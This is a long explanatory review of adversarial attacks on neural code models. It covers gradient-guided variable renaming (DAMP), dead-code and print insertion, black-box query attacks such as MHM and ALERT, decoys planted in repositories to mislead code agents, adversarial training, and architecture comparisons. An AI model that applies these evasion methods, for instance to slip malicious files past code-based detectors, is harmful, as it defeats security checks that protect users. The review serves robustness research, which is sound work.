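# Adversarial vulnerability in neural code models: which architectures are most easily fooled, which adversarial programs are easily learned, and why

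## What does it mean to fool a code model with an equivalent program?

A code model is a neural network that takes source code as input and predicts something about it or continues it. Programmers use code models in editors that complete their lines, tools that flag likely bugs, and assistants that explain or repair whole projects. Since about 2019, researchers have documented that rewriting a program without changing what it does, for instance by renaming a variable, can make a model's correct prediction wrong. A rewritten program that causes such an error is called an adversarial program.

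Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, give two reasons why this robustness matters. A developer who uses a model to understand an unfamiliar code base should not get entirely different explanations for near-identical pieces of code, and a malware detector should not pass a malicious file because of a small edit. Today's large language models are more robust than their predecessors, but they can still be fooled. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested such models on predicting a program's output and found that most withstood meaning-preserving rewrites, but some frontier models unexpectedly did not.

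### What code models do

*Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) sorts the tasks into understanding and generation. In an understanding task, the model picks a label or a score. It decides whether a function contains a bug (defect detection) or whether two functions do the same job (clone detection). In a generation task, the model writes either a one-sentence English summary of a function (summarisation) or more code.

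Much of the early work on adversarial programs used method naming, in which the model predicts a method's name from its body. The task needs no hand labelling, since every method in a public repository already has a name. It is hard because the model must summarize possibly hundreds of expressions in a word or two.

### Five ways to take in a program

Here is a short function in Java. A good naming model should call it something like `square`.

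```java
int f(int n) {
    int r = n * n;
    return r;
}
```

**Token sequence.** The simplest models treat the function as a line of text, 18 tokens long:

```
int  f  (  int  n  )  {  int  r  =  n  *  n  ;  return  r  ;  }
```

Many of them also split compound names into subtokens, so that `indexOfTarget` becomes `index`, `of`, `target`. The seq2seq (sequence-to-sequence) model, a design from machine translation, reads code in this form. The drawback of this form is that the network has to relearn the language's grammar from examples.

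**Abstract syntax tree (AST).** A parser already knows the grammar and can hand its result to the network as a tree. Slightly simplified:

```
Method
├── int
├── f
├── Parameter
│   ├── int
│   └── n
└── Body
    ├── Declare
    │   ├── int
    │   ├── r
    │   └── Multiply
    │       ├── n
    │       └── n
    └── Return
        └── r
```

*Convolutional Neural Networks over Tree Structures for Programming Language Processing* (2014) describes an early model of this kind. It slides small pattern detectors over the whole tree, much as an image network slides filters over a picture, and pools their outputs.

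**AST paths.** Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018), in *code2vec*, cut the tree into routes from one leaf to another. Three of the routes in our function are:

```
r  ↑ Declare ↓ Multiply ↓  n
n  ↑ Multiply ↓  n
r  ↑ Declare ↑ Body ↓ Return ↓  r
```

Each path, together with the two names at its ends, becomes one vector. The network learns how much weight to give each vector and uses their weighted average to represent the whole function. Its successor, *code2seq* (Alon, Levy and colleagues, 2018), takes the same kind of paths as input but generates its output one token at a time, reweighting the paths at each step.

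**Program graph.** Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi (2017), in *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs*, keep the tree as a backbone and add edges for what a compiler knows about the flow of data. For our function the graph contains, among others:

| Edge type | In the example |
|---|---|
| Child | `Multiply` → each `n` below it |
| NextToken | `int` → `r` → `=` → `n` → `*` → … |
| LastRead | second `n` in `n * n` → first `n` |
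| LastWrite | `r` in `return r` → `r` in the declaration |
| ComputedFrom | declared `r` → both `n` in `n * n` |

Every node starts with a vector built from its name and type. In each round, it adds up the messages from its neighbours and uses the sum to update its vector. Allamanis and colleagues run eight rounds. They used the resulting vectors to look for variable misuse, a bug in which a programmer uses one variable where another of the same type belongs. They found real cases in open-source projects.

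**Transformer input.** A transformer reads code as a sequence of subword pieces and uses layers of attention to relate each piece to the others. These models are set apart mostly by their pre-training. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual methods, which are predicting hidden tokens and predicting each token from those before it. CodeBERT was trained in this way on code paired with English descriptions, and GraphCodeBERT added relations between code elements to the training. General-purpose large language models train on code along with books, papers and web text, and need no further training for a particular task. The newest systems are code agents, programs that let a language model search, read and edit a whole repository over many turns.

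All five forms feed the programmer's chosen names into the network. The names appear at the leaves of the tree, at both ends of every path and in the starting vectors of the graph. The forms differ in how far an edit spreads. Renaming `r` in the function above changes 2 of the 18 tokens and the labels of two graph nodes, but no edges. The same edit changes 15 of the 36 paths between the tree's nine leaves, because those 15 start or end at an `r`. Experiments are needed to determine whether this spread makes path models easier to fool.

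### What counts as an equivalent program

A semantics-preserving transformation rewrites a program without changing its behaviour. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines this strictly. On every input, the original and rewritten programs must return the same value or raise the same exception, have the same externally observable effects, and either both halt or both run forever.

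The simplest way to make an equivalent program is to rename a variable. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) took a Java method that sorts an array, which code2vec correctly named `sort` with a probability of 98.54%. When they renamed the variable `array` to `ttypes`, code2vec predicted `contains` with a probability of 99.97%. They also tried dead code, which has no effect on the result. Adding the unused declaration `int upperhexdigits;` to the original method changed the prediction to `escape`, with a probability of 100%. Restructuring changes the form of the statements themselves, for example by changing `if (x > 0)` to `if (0 < x)` or a `for` loop to an equivalent `while` loop.

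Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested code2seq, then the best model for method naming, on a Java method called `indexOfTarget`. It predicted that name exactly. After they added print statements of the kind programmers use for logging, it predicted `search` instead.

This example has two weaknesses. `search` is a reasonable name for a method that looks for a target, though less exact than `indexOfTarget`. The added print statement also changes the program's output, so the new program is not equivalent by the strict definition. None of the 14 transformations that Mahmud and colleagues use adds a print statement. Even so, the right answer has not changed, because the method still returns the index of the target and its author would still call it `indexOfTarget`.

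A change to a program must preserve the right answer to the model's task, and requiring equivalence is a convenient but imperfect way to ensure this. *Adversarial Robustness for Code* (Bielik and Vechev, 2020) uses a space of valid modifications for each program, and Asgari and colleagues report that for type inference it also changes integer constants. Replacing 3 with 7 changes what the program computes, but the constant is still an integer. Conversely, if somebody else renames all the variables in a program, the result is equivalent, but a model that predicts who wrote the code may have some reason to give a different answer.

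No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, or even whether a given line can ever run. So researchers use rewrites that preserve behavior by construction, and sometimes test them as well. Mahmud and colleagues applied each of their transformations at every possible place in three Python projects and ran the projects' own tests, about 43,000 in all. Every test gave the same result as before, which is good evidence of equivalence, though the tests could have missed a change in behavior.

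### Why "small" means something else here

The idea of adversarial examples comes from image recognition, where an attacker shifts each pixel by an amount too slight to see, and the size of the shift has an exact bound. Code can't be changed this way because its symbols are discrete. A name can't be shifted a thousandth of the way from `array` to `ttypes`, and, as Yefet and colleagues remark, a reader can see every change. Attacks on code therefore rely on equivalence, instead of imperceptibility, as the reason the model's answer should stay the same.

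The drawback of requiring only equivalence is that it doesn't limit how much of the program an attacker can change. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that a function with n arguments has roughly as many renamed versions as the vocabulary size raised to the power n. With their vocabulary of 15,000 entries, three arguments give more than three trillion versions. Researchers usually limit the attacker by counting edits. Yefet and colleagues, for example, allow a single variable to be renamed or added. The number of edits is a rough measure of how much a program changes, since renaming one variable can affect dozens of lines while swapping one comparison affects a single line.

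Stealth is a separate matter. Mahmud and colleagues planted decoys in a repository, which were pieces of dead code containing the words an agent would search for. They had to cap the number of decoys because, when there were too many, the agents often noticed and rolled the whole repository back to its earlier state.

### The attacker's problem and the trainer's

Write *x* for a program, *y* for the right answer and *w* for the weights of the model. The loss *L*(*w*, *x*, *y*) is a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training programs small:

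$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, L(w, x, y)$$

An attacker takes the weights as fixed and works on the program. Let *E*(*x*) be the set of programs equivalent to *x* that the rules of the attack allow. The attacker wants the member of that set on which the model does worst:

$$\max_{x' \in E(x)} L(w, x', y)$$

This is the untargeted version, in which any wrong answer counts as a success. In a targeted attack, such as the one that turned `sort` into `contains`, the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance and looks for an equivalent program that makes the loss for that answer small. In both versions, the loss is a proxy for success. An attack succeeds only when the prediction changes, and the loss can move in the attacker's favor without that happening.

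Ramakrishnan and colleagues make the set *E*(*x*) concrete with the k-adversary, an attacker who may apply a sequence of k transformations from a fixed list. Many transformations need a parameter, such as the new name or the text to print. With *t* for the transformations and *r* for their parameters, the attacker's candidates are all programs of the form

$$q(x) = t_k(r_k, \ldots\, t_2(r_2,\, t_1(r_1, x)))$$

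and the k-adversary picks the sequence *q* with the highest loss. Their list has eight transformations, so a 5-adversary has 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences to choose from before it has filled in a single name. They prove that solving the problem exactly is PSPACE-hard in general, which puts it in a class that computer scientists believe to be harder than the corresponding problem for images. Real attacks search only part of the space; for the 5-adversary they sampled ten sequences per program. It follows that a successful attack proves a weakness, while a failed one proves very little.

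How well an attacker can search for adversarial programs depends on their access to the model. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes white-box attacks, which use the model's gradients (how changing each part of the input would change the loss), from black-box attacks, which don't. A black-box attacker may query the model and see its confidence scores, or see only its answer. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack that, and hope the adversarial programs fool the original model too. Mahmud and colleagues use no feedback from the model. They rewrite programs at random and treat the damage they measure as a lower bound on what a real adversary could do.

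Adversarial training builds the attacker into the training:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{x' \in E(x)} L(w, x', y)$$

For each training program, the inner maximization finds the equivalent program on which the current model has the highest loss, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The search then starts over, because a different equivalent program may be the worst for the updated model.

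Data augmentation resembles adversarial training but takes much less compute. It adds transformed programs to the training set, and Yang and colleagues name two differences. The added programs stay fixed, whereas adversarial training generates new ones as the model changes, and augmentation doesn't select programs for high loss. The effect of the second difference can be large. Suppose a variable could take any of 10,000 names and five of them fool the model. A random renaming would pick one of the five once in 2,000 tries on average, while a perfect inner maximization would pick one every time.

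In practice, defences fall somewhere between adversarial training and augmentation. Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the original programs a weight of 0.4 and the adversarial ones 0.6, to preserve accuracy on ordinary code. They choose the worst transformation for a whole batch of programs, because choosing one for each program takes too much computation, and they refresh the adversarial names only every epoch or two (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Researchers therefore use the terms loosely, and a defence called adversarial training in one paper may be called augmentation in another.

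### Two ways to keep score

The attack success rate is the share of originally correct inputs for which an attack finds an adversarial program. The drop in F1 is the difference between the model's average F1 before and after the attack. F1 combines precision (how many of the predicted words are right) with recall (how many of the right words the model predicted), so it gives partial credit. For example, predicting `getArraySize` when the correct name is `getArrayLength` gets two of the three words right and scores 0.67.

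The two measures can identify different models as the weaker one. In a simple example, two models name the same 100 methods. Every name is a single word, so F1 is the percentage of right answers, and the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | 80 | 40 |
| Right after the attack | 40 | 16 |
| Attack success rate | 40 of 80 = 50% | 24 of 40 = 60% |
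| Drop in F1 | 40 points | 24 points |

B is easier to fool if we measure success rate, but A is easier to fool if we measure the drop in F1, because A started with a higher score. A is still the better choice for use under attack, since it gets 40 right against B's 16. Published results show the same conflict between measures. On one Java dataset, Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured a fall from 37.8 to 23.3 for seq2seq and from 41.4 to 24.6 for code2seq, so code2seq lost more points but still finished ahead. Success rate and F1 also differ because F1 gives partial credit. A change from `getArrayLength` to `getArraySize` counts as a full success for the attacker but lowers F1 by only a third.

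Other studies use neither measure. In metamorphic testing, which Asgari and colleagues review across 45 papers, the tester can count how often the prediction changes between a program and its equivalent. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but a model that is consistently wrong in the same way gets a perfect score. Code agents may fail on a second run of the same task, so it makes little sense to say that one particular program fooled the model, and only success rates are informative. Mahmud and colleagues therefore ran each agent 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 rewritten ones, and compared the rates at which it fixed the bug. The largest average drop was 6.7 percentage points.

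### Three questions under one word

Papers on the "robustness" of code models may be about any of three things, and evidence on one is often taken as evidence on the others.

How easily an attacker finds an adversarial program depends as much on the permitted transformations, the attacker's access to the model and the amount of search as on the model itself.

Models also differ in how easily they learn to resist such programs after training on them. A model that is very easy to fool can also be very easy to repair this way. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that seq2seq and code2seq were about equally vulnerable after ordinary training, but adversarial training helped seq2seq far more.

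The last question is why adversarial programs exist at all, and neither kind of experiment settles it. In one trained network, code2vec, `ttypes` pushes the prediction towards `contains`. The cause could lie in the training data, where names usually do indicate what a method is for, in the way the network takes in the program, or in a training objective that rewards only accuracy on ordinary code. Each cause would call for a different remedy.

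## Which changes to a program do the damage?

Renaming a variable to `ttypes` makes a model mistake a sorting method for `contains`, which a person would be unlikely to guess. Yefet and colleagues found that name with DAMP (Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs), a search that uses the model's gradients to rank every name in its vocabulary. How this ranking works explains a lot about which changes hurt a model.

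### How a gradient picks a name

A network looks a name up in a table and computes with the corresponding row of numbers, called its embedding, rather than with the name's letters. Training adjusts the weights using the gradient of the loss with respect to them. DAMP holds the weights fixed and instead takes the gradient with respect to the name's input, which shows how the loss would change if the name changed.

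Write *e* for the embedding of the current name, *e′* for that of a candidate, and *g* for the gradient of the loss at *e*. For a small step, the loss changes by about

$$L(e') - L(e) \approx g \cdot (e' - e)$$

The right-hand side is the first-order gain. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Let *g* = (0.8, −0.5) and *e* = (0.2, 0.1).

| Candidate *e′* | *e′* − *e* | Gain |
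|---|---|---|
| (1.0, −0.4) | (0.8, −0.5) | 0.8 × 0.8 + (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.89 |
| (0.1, 0.3) | (−0.1, 0.2) | 0.8 × (−0.1) + (−0.5) × 0.2 = −0.18 |

An attacker who wants any wrong answer tries the first candidate, which should raise the loss, rather than the second, which should lower it. In a targeted attack, the attacker computes *g* from the loss for the desired wrong answer and picks the candidate with the most negative gain.

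DAMP computes the whole ranking in one pass through the network. It represents the name as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the name's position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives *e*. A row number would have no useful gradient, but the vector's gradient has one entry, *g* · *e′*, for each name in the vocabulary. Since *g* · *e* is the same for every candidate, sorting by these entries gives the same order as sorting by the gain.

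The formula is only reliable for small steps, and names can be far apart. In the example, the step to the first candidate is more than four times as long as *e* itself, so the predicted gain might not appear. DAMP therefore renames the variable and runs the model to check whether the attack worked. If it didn't, DAMP computes a new gradient at the new name and tries again. On code2vec, Yefet and colleagues followed the two best names at each of two steps, so they tried at most six names per variable, which took a few seconds at most.

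Names chosen using the gradient changed 94% of code2vec's correct predictions. Random names, given the same number of tries, changed 66%, so the gradient makes the attack stronger but isn't needed to change most predictions.

### Searching without gradients

An attacker who can only query the model has no gradient to predict the effect of a change, so they have to measure it. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) compared five black-box attacks, four of which rename identifiers. WIR-Random replaces each identifier in turn with an "unknown" symbol and records how much the model's output probabilities change. It then tries up to 30 random names for each identifier, starting with the one that caused the largest change. MHM doesn't rank identifiers; it proposes random names over as many as 100 rounds and tends to keep those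 that do harm. ACCENT looks for names whose embeddings are close to the original's, and ALERT uses a language model to predict names that would fit the surrounding code.

Thoroughness costs queries. WIR-Random needed 213 per program on average and MHM 1,614. A service that logs its traffic might notice the second.

*CodeAttack* (Jha and Reddy, 2023) ranks tokens in much the same way. It masks each token and measures its influence as the difference in the model's summed scores for the correct output before and after masking. CodeBERT then suggests replacements for the most influential tokens. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on every model and task in the paper's main comparison. However, it is also allowed to add or delete an operator, such as a bracket or a plus sign. These edits can change what the program does or stop it from compiling, so the success rates are poor evidence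 of how often equivalent programs fool the models.

An attacker can even choose names without consulting the model. As a baseline, Yefet and colleagues calculated what share of each variable name's appearances were in methods with a given label, and used the names with the highest share. For the target `run`, these names worked 59% of the time, compared with 48% for the names DAMP chose using the model's gradient. The baseline had a higher success rate than DAMP on four of ten targets. It needs only the training data, or perhaps similar data.

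### Why a long vector makes a dangerous name

The part of the gain that depends on the candidate is *g* · *e′*, which equals the length of *g* times the length of *e′* times the cosine of the angle between them. The length of a name's embedding (its norm) therefore determines how far the name can move the loss, and the angle determines the direction. Doubling the first candidate above to (2.0, −0.8) raises its gain from 0.89 to 1.89, while doubling the second to (0.2, 0.6) lowers its gain from −0.18 to −0.25.

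Springer, Reinstadler and O'Reilly (2020), in *STRATA*, trained code2seq on three Java datasets and one Python dataset and compared the lengths of the word vectors. In all four models, vector length rose with how often a word appeared in the training data, then fell for the most common words. A BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads code as a token sequence, showed the same pattern.

Rare words have short embeddings because training only updates a word's embedding when the word appears. About 90% of code2seq's embeddings hardly moved from their random starting values. Springer and colleagues suggest that the embeddings of very common words stay short because those words don't help to tell one method from another. The longest embeddings belong to words that are common enough to learn from but still specific enough to be informative.

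They then attacked code2seq without gradients, by renaming one randomly chosen local variable in each method. Because code2seq adds up the embeddings of a name's first five subtokens, a name that repeats one word five times has an embedding five times as long as that of the word alone. The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100 for the models trained on the smallest and largest Java datasets, both tested on the same methods.

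| New name | Trained on small set | Trained on large set |
|---|---|---|
| None (original program) | 36.9 | 60.8 |
| Any word | 38.1 | 53.6 |
| A long-vector word | 36.2 | 54.2 |
| Any word, five times | 31.0 | 48.8 |
| A long-vector word, five times | 21.4 | 36.0 |
| A frequent word, five times | 23.1 | 38.8 |

A single word with a long vector did about as much damage as any other word, and slightly less on the larger model. Vector length made a big difference only when repeating the word multiplied it. So the experiment supports the idea that vector length matters, but mostly at lengths that an ordinary one-word name doesn't reach.

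The frequent words did nearly as well as the long-vector ones, though choosing them takes only a word count. Neither list was selected for direction, so the gain formula can't fully explain the results. I suspect that a long enough vector outweighs the other names in the method, and that pushing the model away from a correct answer does harm in most directions, but Springer and colleagues didn't test this.

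Targeted attacks also work better with words that have long vectors. To make a chosen word appear in the predicted name, Springer and colleagues renamed a variable to that word repeated five times. On the model trained on the large dataset, this worked 3.9% of the time for words drawn from the whole vocabulary and 37.1% of the time for words with long vectors.

### Damage by transformation

Ramakrishnan and colleagues applied their eight transformations one at a time to seq2seq and code2seq, both trained normally on the small Java dataset. Every transformation except loop unrolling puts a new word into the program. They chose that word either at random or with a gradient search adapted from DAMP. The table shows how many F1 points each model lost. Seq2seq started at 37.8 and code2seq at 41.4.

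| Transformation | seq2seq, random | seq2seq, gradient | code2seq, random | code2seq, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrap the method body in try/catch | 2.5 | 9.4 | 1.4 | 7.8 |
| Add dead code | 4.0 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Insert a print statement | 2.7 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| Rename a field | 2.3 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Rename a parameter | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Rename a local variable | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
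| Replace `true` or `false` with an equivalent expression | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Unroll a while loop once | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The most damaging changes all add something to the program, and most of the damage comes from the word they add. Wrapping a method in try/catch lowered seq2seq's score by 2.5 points when the caught exception had a random name and by 9.4 when the name was chosen using the gradient. The program's structure was the same in both cases, so the choice of name accounts for about seven of the nine points. For code2seq, it accounts for more than six of the eight points it lost.

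The bottom rows are harder to interpret, because an attacker can add a print statement to any method but can only unroll a loop that exists. Springer and colleagues had to put back the methods with no local variable to rename before comparing their results with these. They counted about 40,000 methods with such a variable among the 57,000 test methods in the small Java dataset. If the proportion was the same in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' sample, renaming a local variable would cause losses of roughly 3.1 and 3.6 points on the methods it could affect, still well below the loss from a print statement. Methods with a while loop are probably much rarer, so the zeros for unrolling may be weak evidence of how a model handles an unrolled loop.

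The table also understates what renaming can do, since each new name was a single token. Springer and colleagues used a long-vector word repeated five times as the new name, which cut code2seq's F1 on the same dataset from 42.5 to 31.6, even with the methods that could not be changed included. That 10.9-point loss is slightly larger than the one the print statement caused.

On code2vec, by contrast, renaming did more damage than insertion. DAMP changed 94% of correct predictions by renaming a variable and 78% by adding an unused one. Yefet and colleagues think this is because a variable usually appears in several places, while the unused declaration appears once. They had also removed every method with nothing to rename. So neither insertion nor renaming can be called the more damaging change in general.

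Combining changes also does more damage. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues let the attacker combine five transformations with gradient-chosen words, seq2seq's F1 fell to 11.5 and code2seq's to 15.5. Unrolling a loop had no effect on seq2seq by itself, but it made the other transformations stronger. Choosing words by gradient can partly make up for making fewer changes. Across two models and four datasets, one change with a gradient-chosen word did more damage than five with random words in four of eight cases.

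### The place and the word

The attacks described so far mostly leave the place of the edit to chance. Ramakrishnan and colleagues, for instance, pick a random variable and then search for the worst name to give it. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*, treat the place and the word as two separate choices. Their altered program is

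$$P' = (1 - z)\cdot P + z \cdot u$$

where *P* is the original program as a list of tokens, *z* has a 1 at each place the attacker changes and a 0 elsewhere, and *u* holds the new words. The attacker may change at most *k* sites, where a site is a variable, parameter or field to rename or a spot for a new statement. All occurrences of one variable count as one site.

To search with gradients, they let the entries of *z* and *u* take any value between 0 and 1 and convert the result back into a real program at the end. The search alternates between improving the choice of places with the words fixed and improving the choice of words with the places fixed. The loss was very uneven, so a tiny shift in the input could make the gradient point in the wrong direction. They got better results by averaging the loss over ten slightly shifted inputs, a technique called smoothing.

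The test used a seq2seq model and 2,800 Python functions whose names the model had predicted perfectly. Here the success rate is the share of words in the predicted names that the attack turned from right to wrong.

| Place | Word | One site | Five sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random | Gradient | 19.9% | 37.5% |
| Gradient | Gradient | 23.2% | 43.5% |
| Gradient | Gradient with smoothing | 30.3% | 51.7% |

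Most of the gain came from choosing the word. With one site, this raised the success rate from zero to 19.9%, and choosing the place as well added 3.3 points. Smoothing added another 7.1 points, and since Srikant and colleagues applied it only to the words, this gain also comes mainly from picking better ones. The table has no row for a well-chosen place with a random word, so we can't tell how much choosing the place would help by itself.

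The choice of site can still determine whether an individual attack succeeds. In one of their examples, the name `virtualname` did not change the prediction when it replaced a randomly selected variable, but it fooled the model when the search chose the site. Adding more sites brings diminishing returns. Their best attack succeeded about 50% of the time with five sites and only about 60% with twenty.

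Random changes aren't as harmless as Srikant and colleagues' zeros in the first row suggest. On the same collection of Python code, Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that random words lowered seq2seq's F1 from 34.3 to 29.3. Their attacker kept whichever of the eight transformations did the most damage, and they included functions that the model had already named badly, which may explain some of the gap between the two results.

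Du and colleagues studied location by type of statement, which is closer to how programmers see code. They used MHM and WIR-Random to attack CodeBERT, replacing only identifiers found in one kind of statement. These are MHM's success rates when it replaced one identifier.

| Where the identifier appears | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method name or parameters | 11.0% | 11.2% | 61.3% |
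| `for` | 16.1% | 11.0% | 26.7% |
| `if` | 15.1% | 12.4% | 24.8% |
| `try` | 13.8% | 8.4% | 22.9% |
| `return` | 11.1% | 10.6% | 26.8% |
| `throw` | 10.8% | 7.4% | 25.2% |

The one large difference is in summarisation, where changing the method's name or parameters was more than twice as effective as changing anything else. With three replacements, this attack succeeded 89% of the time. This makes sense because a good method name is a short summary of the method, and in this task the model is given the name.

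For the two tasks where the model picks a label, Du and colleagues single out `for` and `if` statements as good places to attack. The advantage is modest, and the kind of statement may not be the cause. An attacker who renames a loop variable has to rename it everywhere, including in the body of the loop. Functions with a `for` loop may also be longer than average and so have more identifiers (only 741 of the 4,000 clone-detection examples had such a loop), and Du and colleagues found that models are generally easier to fool on programs with more identifiers.

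### Renaming against restructuring

StyleTransfer, the fifth attack in Du and colleagues' comparison, keeps existing names. It swaps `for` and `while` loops, reorders independent statements, turns `switch` into `if`, flips conditions, and adds log lines, try/catch blocks or dead code. It tried up to 500 versions of each program and succeeded 12% of the time on average across three pre-trained models and three tasks. The renaming attacks' average success rates ranged from 20% for ALERT to 58% for MHM.

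The average combines very different results from different tasks. On clone detection, StyleTransfer succeeded less than 1% of the time with all three models. Du and colleagues suspect that the models had already learned to ignore such changes from their training data, where many of the clones are copies with statements added, deleted or moved. On vulnerability detection, StyleTransfer beat ALERT on all three models, with success rates of 22% and 4% on CodeBERT. So on that task, renaming is no longer the more successful attack when the new names have to fit their context, as they do in ALERT.

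Arbitrary renaming doesn't clearly do more damage than other changes either. Springer and colleagues quote results by Rabin and Alipour, who applied simple transformations to code2seq without searching for the worst one. Renaming variables changed 47% of the predictions, swapping loops 43%, reordering statements 44%, and inverting boolean variables 51%. Springer and colleagues' repeated long-vector names changed 86% on the same kind of model, though with different test programs. These figures count every changed prediction, including ones that were already wrong.

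The main advantage of renaming for an attacker is probably the number of options. A `for` loop can be rewritten as a `while` loop and in few other ways, while a variable can take any of tens of thousands of names. A random name does about as much harm as a rewritten loop, but the attacker can keep searching for a more harmful one. None of these comparisons included a current large language model, so the ranking may not hold for one.

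### Do the damaging changes look natural?

DAMP gave a variable in a C# program the name `scsqbhj`, which made a graph model choose the wrong field in a different method. The models in that experiment read names letter by letter, so the search could use any string as a name. A programmer reviewing the code would probably notice a name like this one.

Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate-and-Purify*, had GPT-4 rate the naturalness of successful renaming attacks from 1 to 5, where 5 means the names follow common programming practice. They covered the same three models and three tasks as Du and colleagues, so we can compare the ratings with the success rates. Du and colleagues used their results on statement types to design Beam-Attack.

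| Attack | Average success | Average naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| MHM | 58% | 1.16 |
| WIR-Random | 39% | 1.18 |
| ALERT | 20% | 1.94 |
| Beam-Attack | higher than ALERT | 2.33 |

The most effective attack produced the least natural code. Even ALERT, which is designed to choose names that fit, scored below 2, and Mu and colleagues consider more than 80% of its adversarial programs detectable. In one example, which GPT-4 scored 2, an attack changed `swapBlank` to `swapBlace`, though "Blace" isn't a word, and `copy` to `create` in a method that calls `copyof()`.

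These ratings are probably somewhat harsh. GPT-4 saw the original program next to the altered one, which a reviewer usually wouldn't, and the comparison has no ratings of unaltered programs as a baseline. Programmers might also be more forgiving than a model, or might not notice the names at all.

Du and colleagues measured naturalness differently, by how many identifiers an attack changed and how similar the new code was to the old. They also found that more effective attacks gave less natural results. They suggest that strange names may work because nothing like them appeared in the training data. If so, part of MHM's success shows only that models do badly on unfamiliar input. The trade-off may not be strict, since Beam-Attack is more effective than ALERT and also produces more natural code.

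Mu and colleagues rated only renamings, so there is less evidence about whether inserted code looks ordinary. A log line or a try/catch block looks ordinary enough, but the word inside it, which causes most of the damage, may not. For example, an unused variable called `upperhexdigits` at the end of a sorting method would puzzle anyone who noticed it.

Some damaging names are natural, though. Springer and colleagues took a method that adds up a list of integers and renamed the variable `total` to `answer`. The code2seq model trained on the large Java dataset then changed its prediction for the method's name from `sum` to `getInt`. Many programmers would have chosen `answer` themselves, so a model can encounter this kind of adversarial program without an attacker.

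## Which architectures are most easily fooled: sequences, trees, paths or graphs?

When Yefet and colleagues renamed one variable per program, they changed 94% of code2vec's correct predictions, but only 42% and 16% of those made by two graph models. The models were doing different tasks in different programming languages, and the attacker had more freedom against code2vec, so the gap doesn't show that graphs are much harder to fool than AST paths.

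Except for CodeBERT, all the models in this section belong to families that predate large pre-trained transformers. They still provide the most controlled comparisons, because researchers could train several of them from scratch on the same data.

### What a fair comparison needs

Code2vec and the graph models had different tasks. Code2vec had to pick one of about 200,000 method names, while the graph models chose from two to five variables. If an edit made the predictions random, code2vec would almost never pick the right name, but a graph model would still pick the right variable 20% to 50% of the time.

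Rabin, Bui and colleagues trained code2vec on three Java datasets in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* (2020). Renaming a variable changed 55% of the model's predictions on the smallest dataset and 42% on the largest. Each dataset had its own test programs, which may account for part of the gap.

Yefet and colleagues used different transformations against code2vec and the graph models. They could rename any variable in the method when attacking code2vec, but when attacking the graph models they could rename only a variable that was neither the correct answer nor the wrong answer they were aiming for.

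A fair comparison of architectures requires attacking each one with the same search. *TreeCaps* (2020) reports that TBCNN, the tree network with sliding pattern detectors, changed 17% of its predictions on average when programs were rewritten. In *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* (2022), an attack that tried random names over many rounds cut TBCNN's score by 65%. The tasks and measures also differ, but a repeated search will nearly always find more errors than a single try.

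A fair comparison of architectures needs models with similar clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered programs, because a model that gives the same answer to everything can't be fooled. The 2022 study ran into this problem when it adapted CodeBERT to clone detection on a dataset with about 14 non-clones for every clone. The model answered "not a clone" almost every time, which made it about 93% accurate but useless, and the study left it out of that test.

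The table shows how far each comparison meets these conditions. It includes Ramakrishnan and colleagues' comparison of seq2seq and code2seq, and one by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*.

| Comparison | Task | Data | Transformations | Search | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yefet and colleagues, paths and graphs | different | different | different | different | not comparable |
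| Yefet and colleagues, two graph models | same | same | same | different | not matched |
| Rabin and colleagues, paths and graphs | same | same | same | none | often far apart |
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues, sequences and paths | same | same | same | same | close |
| Zhang and colleagues, sequences and trees | same | same | same | same method, different vocabularies | 5 points apart |
| *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models*, sequences and trees | same | same | same | same methods, different vocabularies | close on some tasks |

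### Paths against graphs

Yefet and colleagues' experiment included two graph models: GGNN (gated graph neural network), which Allamanis and colleagues used to find misused variables, and the newer GNN-FiLM. The message sent along an edge depends only on the sending node in GGNN, but also on the receiving node in GNN-FiLM.

GNN-FiLM was much harder to fool than GGNN, even though the attacker had ten gradient steps against it and only three against GGNN. The gap would probably be wider if both attacks had the same number of steps. Yefet and colleagues suggest that GNN-FiLM's messages are harder to corrupt by changing one node because each is computed from two. They also suspect that GNN-FiLM relies more on the program's structure and GGNN more on names, but they tested neither idea.

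The difference between the graph models appeared only when the attacker used gradients. Changing the letters of a name at random, with the same number of tries, fooled both about 4% of the time. Random names fooled code2vec 66% of the time.

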